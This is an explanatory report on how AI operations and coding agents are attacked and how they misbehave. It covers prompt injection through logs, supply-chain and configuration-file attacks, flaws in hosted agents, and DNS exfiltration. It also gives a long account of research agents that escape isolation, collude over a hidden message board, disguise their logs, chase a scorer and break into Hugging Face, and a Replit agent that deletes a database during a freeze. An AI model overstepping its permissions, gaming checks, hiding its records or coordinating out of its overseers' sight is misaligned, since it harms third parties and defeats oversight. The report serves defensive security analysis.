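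A run counted as a success if the agent proposed the fix the attacker wanted. Another model judged this, and the researchers checked 20 of its judgments by hand and found no mistakes. Their breakdown of failed runs lists 20 failures, which would put the overall success rate at 89%. Both figures measure how often the agent gave bad advice, which does damage only when a person or a program acts on it.

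An engineer who reviews that advice may still miss the problem, because the agents often added true details that the attacker had not supplied, such as the exact version of the web server. Anyone who checked those details would find them correct and might trust the rest of the diagnosis.

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models in April 2026, some of them newer than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, by planting commands in cloud logs, error reports and software build output. The test ran each model five times on each of 32 planted texts, and intercepted the agents' commands so that none took effect. When the agent's instructions allowed it to fix problems, Llama 3.3 70B issued the planted command in 86% of trials and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. When the instructions allowed only investigation, Llama's rate fell to 30% and no other model's exceeded 2%.

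An agent could avoid the planted command and still issue another dangerous one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 noticed the injection in 72% of trials, yet in 19% it issued some other command that Shah's rules classed as dangerous. It issued none when the logs were harmless, so the planted text probably influenced it. Llama issued dangerous commands even without an attacker, in 44% of trials with harmless logs. Shah identified dangerous commands by matching text patterns, a method Shah calls brittle. The wide gap between models suggests that choosing a better one helps a good deal, but Tenet still succeeded nine times in ten four months later.

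Filters that scan for injected instructions barely helped in either study. Pasquini and colleagues ran three of them on every line the agent received. Microsoft's and Meta's filters caught none of the planted diagnoses, and a research system called DataSentinel caught 15%. In Shah's test, Microsoft's filter caught one of the 32 planted texts and Google's caught none, although both recognised the texts when Shah tested them outside the log. Advice to change a setting looks suspicious on its own but ordinary in logs and incident reports, which often contain such advice.

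#### Removing the outsider's words

Pasquini and colleagues propose a defence, AIOpsShield, that removes any text an outsider could have written, without trying to judge whether the text is hostile. Before the agent goes into service, a program sends a marker word to every part of the application it can find, then searches the telemetry for it. An attacker's words could reach any field where the marker appears. A language model then writes templates that separate these fields from the ones the application fills in itself.

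Once the agent is running, AIOpsShield replaces the visitor's text with a label such as "User#12" before the agent reads it. The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can see that a series of errors comes from a single user. Engineers can still read the original log.

The setup produced 84 templates for the social network, 12 for the hotel application and 132 for the shop. When the researchers repeated their attacks, all of them failed. The shield barely reduced the agent's usefulness. In 36 attempts to diagnose or repair ordinary faults, the agent succeeded 17 times with the shield and 18 times without it.

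The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks because AIOpsShield found the fields to protect with the same crawling and error-provoking tool that delivered the attacks. The attacks were therefore unlikely to reach a field that the setup had missed. A real attacker might find a page the tool overlooked, or one that engineers added after the setup. Pasquini and colleagues argue that defenders have the advantage because they know their own source code, and advise engineers to add missing pages and check the templates by hand. They also accept that some telemetry may have too little structure for a template to work.

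The test of usefulness had a similar limit, because it involved faults such as a wrong port number, which don't depend on what visitors type. If a program crashed only on names containing an unusual character, an agent that saw only "User#12" in place of the name would struggle to find out why.

No one appears to have independently tested AIOpsShield since. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, November 2026) repeats the published result without retesting the defence. The closest evidence is on simpler defences. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) planted instructions in security logs and asked GPT-4o mini, a small model with no tools, to classify the entries, summarise them or recommend a response. With no defence, the attacks succeeded in 27% of cases on average. Deleting suspicious phrases from the logs reduced this to 13%, and limiting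 the model to a few fixed answers reduced it to 12%.

Even after suspicious phrases were deleted, notes forged to look as if they came from a security administrator led the model to label 22% of the malicious entries harmless. AIOpsShield would remove such a note without having to recognise it, as long as its setup had identified the field containing it.

Its approach of replacing text with labels works less well on other things an agent reads. An agent can usually do without a visitor's username, but it needs the actual words of a runbook, which is a set of written instructions for handling known faults. Help Net Security's *When your AI assistant has the keys to production* (2026) reports on a survey of attacks through runbooks, support tickets and chat messages. An attacker who alters a runbook can bias the agent's diagnosis. Flooding the document collection with unhelpful material can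 make the agent refuse to act, which stalls repairs during an incident.

For tickets and runbooks, the more dependable safeguard is to limit what the agent can do after it has read them. A debugging agent that can only read logs and describe resources can still give bad advice, but Shah notes that it cannot grant anyone new permissions, even if a log contains instructions to do so.

Limits on where an agent may send data have to be precise. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) describes a test by the security firm Mandiant on an assistant that managed a company's code and release pipelines. The testers convinced the assistant that it was in an authorised security exercise, and it copied private code to an account they controlled on the code-hosting site GitHub. The company had approved GitHub as a destination, which allowed transfers to the testers'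 account as well as the company's own.

### Through the software supply chain

An attacker who can change the agent's software doesn't have to wait for it to read a particular log. In July 2025, somebody inserted a destructive prompt into Amazon Q Developer, AWS's coding assistant extension for the editor Visual Studio Code. AWS builds the extension automatically from source code in a public repository. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the build system's configuration contained a GitHub token with overly broad permissions. The attacker used the token to add code to the repository, and the release process automatically included it in version 1.84.0.

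AWS's bulletin mentions only malicious code. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* (2026), which draws on a Center for Internet Security report, says the update added a prompt telling the agent to delete files, terminate AWS servers and remove cloud data. Customers received the code, but a syntax error kept it from running. AWS says the code changed no services or customer environments. The company revoked the token, removed the code, released version 1.85.0 and told customers to stop using all copies of 1.84.0.

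The attacker controlled only a small part of the extension. If the code had run, the agent would have supplied the ability to issue commands and whatever cloud access it found on each developer's machine. It could also have worked out for itself what there was to destroy. Someone writing a conventional destructive program has to include the destructive commands in advance, so security scanners can look for them, but a short English prompt may contain none.

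A token with narrower permissions would have stopped the attack at the start. A reviewer who compared the release with the list of approved changes might have caught it later. Instead, a mistake by the attacker protected the people who installed version 1.84.0.

A month later, attackers got much further with nx, a software-building tool that developers download from npm, a public library of JavaScript packages. They gained the ability to publish under the project's name and released versions that contained a credential stealer. The Hacker News (2026) relays Google's account of the theft at one company. An employee was using a code editor with an nx plugin, which triggered an update that ran the stealer. The stealer used an AI tool already on the machine to search for sensitive information and took the employee's GitHub token.

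Two days after the theft, a group that Google calls UNC6426 began using the token to explore the company's GitHub environment, where it obtained the credentials of a service account, which is an account for programs rather than people. The company had set up AWS to trust its GitHub workflows, so the group could use this account to get temporary AWS tokens for a role that deployed infrastructure. That role could create other roles, and the group used it to create one with full administrator rights. It took the group less than 72 hours to get from the stolen token to administrator rights.

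With those rights, the group copied the company's stored files and terminated production servers and databases. It also made the company's private code repositories public.

AI played a limited part in this attack. The tool on the employee's machine helped the stealer search for secrets, but the published account mentions no AI in the later stages. The security firm Socket, quoted in The Hacker News, calls the technique AI-assisted supply chain abuse and warns that any program able to start an AI assistant gains the assistant's access. The employee had presumably let the tool read files so that it could help with programming, and that access also made it useful to the stealer.

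A package manager that refuses to run scripts during installation could have blocked the stealer. If the deployment role had been unable to create administrators, the group could have done only what that role already allowed. The AWS tokens were short-lived, but this made little difference because the administrator role the group created with them outlasted them.

Attackers also combine supply-chain attacks with attacks through data. Help Net Security reports that Mandiant responded in March 2026 to supply-chain compromises associated with the group TeamPCP. The group stole credentials for AI services and used prompt injection against coding assistants and AI security scanners, among other techniques. A month earlier, VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, had found malicious add-ons for the OpenClaw agent that posed as automation packages. Cleaning the logs would not protect a company that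 installed one of these add-ons. Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge that AIOpsShield cannot stop a malicious tool from feeding instructions directly to the agent.

### Through files in a project

Developers often open projects that strangers wrote, to try out a library or investigate a bug. A project usually includes configuration files, and some of these can contain commands for the developer's tools to run. This can be convenient when colleagues wrote the files, but if the tools run the commands without the developer's approval, an attacker can use the files to run commands on the developer's computer.

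AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) describes a flaw of this kind in Language Servers for AWS, the background software behind the Amazon Q plugins for four families of code editor. (A CVE number identifies a publicly listed security flaw.) In versions before 1.65.0, opening a malicious project could make the software automatically run commands from the project's configuration files. The bulletin credits the security firm Wiz with collaborating on the disclosure and mentions no attacks that used the flaw.

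In this attack, the attacker controls the project's files, and the assistant's supporting software can run commands contained in them. The model does not need to read the commands or decide anything, so training it to resist prompt injection or asking it to explain each step would not stop the attack. The commands would normally run with the developer's access to the machine, including any cloud credentials stored there.

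The flaw worked only if the developer, when prompted, chose to trust the project. This prompt offers limited protection because developers have to answer it before they have had much chance to look at the files. They may agree just to get the editor's normal features, without realising that this also lets a configuration file start programs. A separate prompt showing the exact command would give them something specific to refuse. Opening unfamiliar projects on a machine without cloud credentials would limit the damage if they trusted a malicious project.

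The second flaw in the bulletin, CVE-2026-12958, involved links in a project that look like ordinary files but point somewhere else on the machine. The software didn't check where these links led, so a malicious link could take it outside the folder the developer had agreed to trust. AWS fixed this in version 1.69.0, which also contains the fix for the first flaw. AWS offered no workaround for either flaw, so developers on older versions had to update.

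### Through flaws in the hosted service

Customers who use a hosted agent don't have to run the software themselves, but they depend on the provider to control who can reach it. In 2026, one flaw in Azure SRE Agent involved authentication, which establishes who is connecting, and another involved authorisation, which decides what that person may do.

Microsoft's *Azure SRE Agent Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2 April 2026) describes the first flaw, CVE-2026-32173, which was in the SignalR hub of the agent's gateway. SignalR is Microsoft's technology for sending live updates, and programs connect to a hub to receive them. The hub did not authenticate connections properly, so an unauthorised outsider could obtain information over the network.

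Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 8.6 out of 10. According to its scoring, an attacker needed no existing privileges and no action by a victim. The attacker could cause a serious loss of confidentiality but could not alter data or interrupt the service. The record doesn't include details of which information was exposed. The day after publication, the US cybersecurity agency CISA reported no known exploitation but judged that an attacker could automate the attack. The flaw affected only software that Microsoft hosts, so customers had no version of their own to update.

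The second flaw, CVE-2026-62830, was in authorisation. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-62830* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute dated 7 August, says that a missing check let an attacker with some authorised access use the network to gain further privileges, and rates the severity at 9.9. The entry names the product but not the affected component or the privileges an attacker could gain. Unlike the first flaw, this one required existing access, so the attacker might be an employee with limited access or an outsider who had taken over that employee's account.

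Microsoft documents extensive isolation for the same product, including an arrangement that keeps credentials away from the model and the code it runs. Most of this isolation applies after somebody has already connected and given the agent work to do:

| Layer | What it controls | Flaw or documented protection |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming connections | Who can connect to the service | Flaw: the gateway's SignalR hub did not authenticate properly (CVE-2026-32173) |
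| Permissions within the service | What an authorised user can do | Flaw: an authorisation check was missing (CVE-2026-62830) |
| Running tools | What the agent's commands can reach | A small virtual machine for each agent, separate from the model's reasoning |
| Credentials | Where tokens are held | A separate service that issues them to individual tools |
| Outgoing connections | Where tools can send requests | A proxy that checks every request |
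| Stored data | Which customer's records an agent can reach | A separate database for each customer and a storage account for each agent |

Microsoft says each area of protection operates independently, so a compromise in one doesn't spread to others. That may be true of the lower four rows, but it doesn't help much when the service accepts an attacker as an authorized user. The sandbox would run the attacker's commands, the credential service would issue genuine tokens, and the proxy would forward requests to approved addresses. An attacker who can give the agent orders doesn't need to steal its credentials, which Microsoft describes as "structurally impossible" under this design. There is no public information on whether CVE-2026-62830 let attackers give the agent orders.

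Microsoft says the agent keeps raw query results in memory only during a conversation and never writes them to permanent storage. This reduces what a thief could later find in the database, but it would not stop an eavesdropper from reading the results as they arrive, if the exposed hub carried them. Conversations with an operations agent can be unusually revealing because the agent gathers logs, settings and error messages from many systems to explain a fault.

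The service lacked proper authentication of every connection to the hub and an authorisation check before each privileged action, both ordinary safeguards for any online service. Only Microsoft could add them. Customers could reduce the consequences by giving the agent access to fewer resources and by keeping passwords out of logs. They would have had more trouble finding out whether anybody had been listening, because Microsoft's list of the records it sends customers includes the agent's conversations, tool calls and errors, but not who connected to the hub.

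## Why do controls written for known dangers miss new ones?

Microsoft could repair the login check on its agent's hub because somebody had found the flaw. Many security controls begin this way, with engineers writing a rule or filter against a danger someone has described. Such a control may work as designed and still miss the next danger. It may be only a request to the model that nothing enforces. It may check the wrong thing, or look at each step separately. A control that worked for years can also fail because agents have become able to do something its designers thought unlikely.

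### An instruction is not enforcement

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, an online coding service. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the system, and told the agent to change nothing without permission. The agent deleted the live database anyway. According to Lemkin's posts at the time, the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost 1,200 companies.

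The freeze existed only as text that the model read, so the database didn't enforce it. The agent's credential allowed deletion, and the database carried out the command. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing an automatic separation between development and production databases, which doesn't depend on how the model interprets an instruction.

Instructions still change how often an agent does harm, as Shah's test of planted log entries showed. But the remaining risk depends on the model, the wording and whatever else the model has read, so an operator can't predict it.

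### A list can cover the wrong property

A denylist fails whenever somebody thinks of a harmful action it doesn't include, so security engineers usually prefer an allowlist. But an allowlist of commands is safe only if every approved command is harmless with every possible input.

Early versions of Anthropic's Claude Code ran certain commands without asking the developer because they seemed to only read or diagnose. Some of these commands looked up the internet address of a domain name. A lookup sends the name to outside servers, so whoever chooses the name can use it to send out information. *Claude Code: Data Exfiltration with DNS* (Rehberger, 2025) showed that a hidden instruction in a project could make the agent send out a developer's secrets this way. Commands had been approved by name, although the risk depended on whether they could send data off the machine. Anthropic fixed the flaw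 in June 2025.

OpenAI's ChatGPT had a similar gap. It runs code in a sandbox that blocked ordinary web traffic but still allowed domain lookups. According to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, the security firm Check Point showed that these lookups could carry user data out and commands back in. OpenAI deployed a fix on 20 February 2026, and there was no evidence that anyone had used the channel maliciously. Attackers had hidden data in domain lookups for years before AI agents existed. The designers of both products knew that agents might leak data, but their controls covered only some of the ways a computer can send it.

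### Permitted steps can add up to harm

In May 2026 OpenAI was training agents that were supposed to work separately. They shared a credential for an internal package store, a service that holds software components for programs to install. On 12 May one agent needed a file that its task had left out, so it saved a note in the store asking whether another agent had it. The next day, other agents found notes like this and began to leave their own.

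The agents were allowed to save and read files. OpenAI explains in its technical report on the incident that they built a message board with the credential it had given them, without exploiting any flaw. Together, the permitted steps removed the separation between the agents.

A permission check normally evaluates one request at a time. To notice the message board, OpenAI would have needed a control that compared different agents' activity in the store over several days, and someone would have had to suspect that agents might write to each other there.

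### An assumption about agents can expire

Companies receive far more faint warnings than they can investigate, so their monitoring systems alert staff only when a signal passes a threshold. This is reasonable for human intruders, who have time to try only a limited number of routes. But when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, their scouting appeared as low-confidence probes that each fell below the alert threshold, according to SANS, a security training institute. The agents could make thousands of probes and replace each failed one immediately.

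OpenAI now advises companies to stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction, proceeds one step at a time or is limited by the attackers' attention. Companies that give developers broad cloud roles likewise assume that a cautious human will use them.

People can easily miss that an assumption behind a control is no longer true, because the control itself hasn't changed. An auditor who checks that the threshold is still set, or that the role still has its approved permissions, will find nothing wrong.

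### Detectors fail against attackers who adapt

Developers often build detectors from examples of past attacks and then test them on similar attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) instead used attacks that adapted to each defence, testing 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own rules). In one method, a program proposed an attack, measured how well it worked and revised it.

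The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the attack success rates originally reported for most were near zero. The researchers also ran a prize competition with more than 500 participants, who beat every defence they faced.

These figures probably overstate the danger from an outsider who plants one sentence in a log, because the outsider may get few attempts and no feedback. But an attacker who can get a copy of the filter can practise in private, as the espionage group that Anthropic disrupted did with its malware. A filter may still be worth having against careless attackers, as long as nobody assumes it will catch new attacks as often as it caught old ones in tests.

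### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

The message board that began in May ended in a break-in at another company. OpenAI and Hugging Face have each published detailed accounts. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives another, by outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and studied about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, with AI agents doing much of the reading.

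#### What the isolation was meant to prevent

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures whether an agent can turn a software flaw into a working attack. An agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a flag, a piece of data inside the target. OpenAI uses the results to decide what safeguards a model needs before release.

The evaluations ran without OpenAI's production safeguards. OpenAI removed the classifiers that block dangerous cyber work because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. The agents also lacked the instructions and the automatic review of risky actions that OpenAI uses in its products. OpenAI did not run its monitors of chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. One of the two models involved was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. The other, which did most of the damage, was an internal research model that OpenAI had trained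 for persistence and never meant to release.

Each agent worked in its own container with no direct connection to the internet. The package store, Artifactory, which OpenAI hosted itself, could download software from the internet for the agents. OpenAI designed these controls to prevent uncontrolled outgoing traffic and connections to prohibited destinations, and to show which model had done what on the network.

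The agents were also supposed to be isolated from each other, but Wijk and colleagues note that Artifactory isn't designed to keep its users' activity separate. OpenAI had placed a service with internet access inside the boundary and given every agent a way to use it.

#### Warnings from May to July

OpenAI had several chances to discover the problem:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | How OpenAI responded |
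|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet by making the package store send requests for them | An internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access around this time, but the evaluations and training continued |
| 26 June | Used an unknown flaw to become administrators of the store | No alert that day |
| 27 June | Scanned OpenAI's internal research network | Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and saw the message board; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
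| 4–6 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | Responders found the administrator-level break-in, removed the shared credential, blocked the routes they knew about and rebuilt the store |
| 7 July | | OpenAI resumed cyber evaluations |

The June alert was probably easy to misread. An evaluation of hacking ability is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking, so once the responders traced the scan to ExploitGym, they had an innocent explanation. They could have asked whether the hacking was aimed at the right target.

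By 5 July OpenAI knew it had a serious security problem, but its repairs addressed a software flaw and an exposed credential. The leaders of the response did not know about the message board or what communication between agents implied, even though another team had noticed it in May and responders had described it in June. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem.

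The repairs worked for less than two days. Early on 8 July, agents reached the internet again. They also rebuilt the message board by writing messages in the names of folders instead of in files. This required only the permissions they needed to install packages.

Rebuilding the store had erased the old messages but could not undo what the research model had learned. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates the start of that model's training to 11 June, when the first message board was in use. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says training had reinforced this kind of behaviour. In one training run, agents shared data through unauthorised channels more and more often. OpenAI had closed one route but kept a model that had been rewarded for finding such routes.

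#### How a test became an intrusion

Starting on 8 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. Roughly 1,200 joined the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later attacked Hugging Face.

Most of the models that used the board had tasks that may have been impossible. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. The models rarely gave up, and the longer OpenAI let them reason, the more likely they were to find the board and take part.

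The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without solving anything. They could have submitted them and passed, but after reading the published ExploitGym paper, they believed the scorer would also check whether they had obtained the flag in the intended way. OpenAI's version had no such check, but the agents spent days trying to defeat it, with one agent giving hundreds of assignments to others. The work included disguising their own records and looking for more information about the scorer, which they thought Hugging Face might have.

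On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed in a public dataset, and posted them on the board. The next day agents used this kind of access to upload specially built datasets. Hugging Face's servers process uploaded datasets automatically, and flaws in that process let the agents obtain the servers' own credentials and then run commands on the servers. Within 13 hours of first running a command on one server, the agents had administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of machines managed together).

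Some agents recognised that this was wrong. One wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but continued because of its goal. Another stopped because its instructions did not cover Hugging Face. A third then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the second agent treated the message as permission. Other agents refused to take part. Only the agents' own understanding of the task enforced its limits, and enough of them ignored those limits for the attack to succeed.

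#### How much they reached

The agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They gathered credentials for the company's private network, cloud accounts and staff messaging system. They also changed a private repository and started an automated workflow there, but nothing they wrote reached a release.

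Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (27 July 2026) reconstructs the attack from the agents' logs. Its summary, which Schneier (2026) reprints in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, reports about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed connected to ExploitGym or a related test, CyberGym. They also read records about searches on the dataset server. Hugging Face had earlier checked its published packages and found no tampering.

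On the way, the agents used other people's systems. They took over a test application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open, and used it as a base. On another service, they stored stolen material in an account whose owner's credential was already public.

On 19 July, agents also gained administrator control of a cluster in OpenAI's own research systems and read 956 stored secrets. They took over one machine by adapting a published attack on a recently disclosed Linux flaw. In a separate run, agents using a different model found key material that earlier agents had left in the package store and used it to gain administrator control again. OpenAI says none of this affected customer data or its products.

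#### How each company found out

Hugging Face detected the intrusion first. It uses language models to sort through security warnings, and says they exposed the attack by connecting separate signals. Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* adds that the system made those connections but failed to alert the on-call team. Hugging Face says it has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

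Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. On 17 July OpenAI, as a customer, asked the company whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.

Two days later OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about unusual use of credentials in its package store. Its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had saved, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked two of them because the intruder had used them. It had also seen the address of OpenAI's package store during its own investigation. Nine days had passed since the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, and almost eight weeks since an OpenAI team noticed forbidden internet access.

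#### Where the accounts differ

The companies agree on the course of the attack but describe the attacker and its purpose differently. Hugging Face's *Anatomy* refers mostly to a single agent trying to steal test solutions. Hugging Face inferred this from the logs it had recovered, without access to OpenAI's records. Wijk and colleagues, who read the agents' reasoning, describe hundreds of agents that seemed mainly to be trying to understand the scorer. Their explanation is more convincing, since the agents already had a way to produce the flags. OpenAI's August reports contain both explanations. The technical report stresses the search for solutions, while the shorter article says many agents kept attacking because of what they believed about the scorer.

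In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called the test environment "highly isolated" and said its security team had discovered the activity internally. The statement did not mention the warnings from May to early July. The August report mentions them and shows that OpenAI recognised its own role only after comparing evidence with Hugging Face.

Published accounts disagree about whether agents have successfully falsified logs. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had done so in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, always on a small scale, by making it appear that they had run a different command. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the final logs used by its graders and monitors. Both may be true if OpenAI keeps a separate record that the agents couldn't alter, but the published accounts don't settle this.

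#### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI shut down ExploitGym, removed the package store from that research environment and locked away the research model. It also paused part of its training of new models, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August.

The repairs of early July blocked routes that agents were known to have used. The August plan aims to leave agents few or no paths out of a cluster, even if they take over all of it. Risky workloads must run in separate virtual machines behind two independent layers of network controls, and they may not reach the internet indirectly through another service. OpenAI also wants to stop a compromised service from changing its own network limits. Unlike the July repairs, these rules could contain agents that exploit an undiscovered flaw in the package store.

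OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever it trains or evaluates a tool-using model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also writing rules about who must be told about unusual model behaviour and who can stop a run. It is training models to report that a task is broken, or to stop, when they can't complete it properly.

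OpenAI says its new monitoring would have caught the initial activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had studied these behaviours and then improved its monitors' ability to spot them, so the result is better evidence that OpenAI would catch a repeat than that it would catch something different.

OpenAI also tested the models with the production safeguards in ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software. In some tests, these safeguards reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how often a customer's agent would behave this way.

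A low rate may still be too high when many agents share what they find, because one success can serve them all. Suppose each of 10,000 agents had a one-in-10,000 chance of breaking out, independently of the others. The chance that at least one would succeed is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 0.63

or about 63%.

### Would ordinary security have been enough?

Many security specialists think the known controls are adequate if companies use them. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported that attacks by people using AI agents had risen markedly since September. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen.

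The Hugging Face incident offers this view a good deal of support. SANS Internet Storm Center calls the techniques mundane and only the autonomy new. Sophos' *When the attacker is an AI agent* argues that security fundamentals still decide the outcome. Hugging Face itself thought a human attacker could have found and used the same flaws, as Willison reports, and saw speed as the main difference. Sorting the agents' actions by novelty shows how much was familiar:

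| What the agents did | How new it was | Ordinary control that addresses it |
|---|---|---|
| Used credentials that people had left in public | Old | Finding and revoking exposed credentials |
| Made the package store fetch things for them | Old technique, partly through unknown flaws | Limiting where the store can connect |
| Uploaded datasets that made servers run commands | Old technique, unknown flaws | Isolating the servers that process strangers' files |
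| Spread from one server to whole clusters | Old | Least privilege for the servers' own accounts |
| Left messages for each other in the package store | Old technique, unforeseen users | A separate store for each test |
| Pooled the work of hundreds of agents from separate tests | New, as far as anyone has reported | No established control |

OpenAI describes the incident as the first known case of a group of agents attacking without authorisation. Almost every step used an old technique, but OpenAI had not expected such an attack from software it was testing inside its own network. A company can know a technique well and still have no control against it where it expects no attacker.

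The controls in the right-hand column differ from a filter or a list of forbidden commands because least privilege and isolation limit what an intruder can reach, however the intruder got in. This means they can work against dangers nobody has described. The Centre's argument therefore supports general limits more strongly than controls written for particular attacks. The Centre was also describing attacks it had already seen, many of which used cheap open models.

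Low benchmark scores are now a weaker reason for optimism. The Storm Center pointed out that the strongest models solved only about 10–20% of exploitation tasks on benchmarks such as ExploitGym. By the time of the incident, OpenAI's models had together solved 700 of the 898 tasks at least once. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI's counts a task as solved if any of many attempts succeeded, but an attacker can also make many attempts.

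A harder objection to answer is that people may not be able to apply good practice well enough. OpenAI agrees that least privilege, isolation and strong authentication are as vital as ever, but warns that agents may find a single misconfiguration in an otherwise perfect system. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers doubt better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents as agents improve. OpenAI already had sandboxes, network limits, security monitoring and staff on call. The staff who saw the message board in June advised that the test could continue, and agents got around the network limits within two days of the July repairs.

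## How narrowly can an agent's permissions be drawn?

An agent can't delete a database if its role has no permission to delete databases, whatever led it to try. In the retailer's example, a role without that permission would have blocked all four versions of the request to delete `orders-archive`, and whoever wrote the role wouldn't have needed to foresee any of them.

Few companies draw permissions this tightly. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub had more permissions than they needed, and a vendor's analysis in which cloud identities used 1% of the permissions they had. Excess permissions tend to stay in place because the people who hold them rarely use them. An agent may well use them, either because it has read a planted instruction or because it is trying everything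 it can to finish a task.

### Treating the model as untrusted

An operating system limits which files a program can open, whether or not the program is safe. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia, several universities and elsewhere, proposes treating AI models the same way. They argue that software outside the model should check each action against a policy and block the forbidden ones. They make no assumptions about how the model will behave, including whether it will resist manipulation or has picked up aims its developer never intended.

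Security then depends on the trusted computing base, the parts that must work correctly for the rules to hold. These include the operating system, the sandbox, the policy and the reference monitor. The researchers want this base to be small because a small program has fewer flaws to exploit, and they warn that the model itself may try to exploit them. They also insist on complete mediation, which means the reference monitor must check every request.

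The researchers apply these ideas to eleven real attacks on AI products, including the leak through domain lookups in Claude Code. Their summary table lists excess permissions in six, and they add a seventh in their discussion, in which an instruction planted in ChatGPT's memory feature made the app send the user's later conversations to an attacker. In all eleven, data flowed somewhere it shouldn't have. The researchers selected the cases, so the counts are weak evidence of how common each failure is.

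Many developers would rather make the model harder to fool. The researchers welcome that as an extra layer but don't want security to depend on it, because a model may behave differently from one run to the next and persistent attackers have kept finding inputs that work. Also, if engineers remove a permission from a written policy and change nothing else, everything the old policy blocked stays blocked, whereas retraining a model to fix one failure may bring back another.

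Other critics doubt that any safeguards can contain a sufficiently capable model, and they can cite OpenAI's agents as evidence. The researchers reply that the containment was incomplete, because the shared package store gave the agents an indirect route to the internet and a channel between sandboxes.

That diagnosis is convincing, but it came after the event. Engineers who know the right principles still have to find every shared service in a large network. The researchers accept that such enclosures are difficult to build and check, especially around large general-purpose services.

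They also concede that perfect enforcement doesn't make a policy right. A reference monitor will enforce a rule that permits too much just as reliably as a good one. There is no established method for translating the terms rule writers think in, such as "harmful" and "sensitive", into the requests the control plane receives, such as `CreateRoute`.

### The layers around AWS's agent

Before AWS's hosted agent can change anything, the customer has to create a separate role for changes. The ready-made policy for that role, AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026), allows every action in the customer's account except those in nine service families. Most of these deal with users, roles, logins and temporary credentials. The others cover account settings, the organisations that group accounts, and sharing resources between accounts. Eight exceptions restore small permissions, such as listing the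 account's roles.

Takayama, who tested the feature in August, found this rather broad. AWS's documentation, which Takayama quotes, calls the role a ceiling because the agent never works with all of the role's permissions. When an operator approves a change, AWS issues temporary credentials with a session policy, which expires with them and limits them to the approved operation on the approved resources. IAM permits a request only if the role and the session policy both allow it.

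AWS keeps a list of supported actions, and the agent can include only those actions in a session policy.

AWS also has the agent refuse some operations even when its role permits them and the operator approves. These include deleting resources, changing permissions boundaries (which cap what a role's other policies can grant), and passing a role to another service. If the agent could start a machine with an administrator role attached, for example, it could use that machine to do things it isn't allowed to do directly.

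The effective permission is therefore

E = (R ∩ S) − F

where R is the set of requests the role allows, S is the set the session policy allows and F is the set of fixed refusals. S can contain only actions from AWS's supported list.

Four requests show how the layers work together. A route sets where a network sends traffic, a security group is a firewall around a machine or database, and an identity policy lists what a user or role may do.

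| Request | Role with AWS's policy | Session policy | Fixed refusals | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a route | Allows it | Allows it once an operator approves | Don't apply | The change runs |
| Open a security group | Allows it | Can't include it, because the action isn't on the supported list | Don't apply | Blocked |
| Delete a storage bucket | Allows it | Makes no difference | Apply, even after approval | Blocked |
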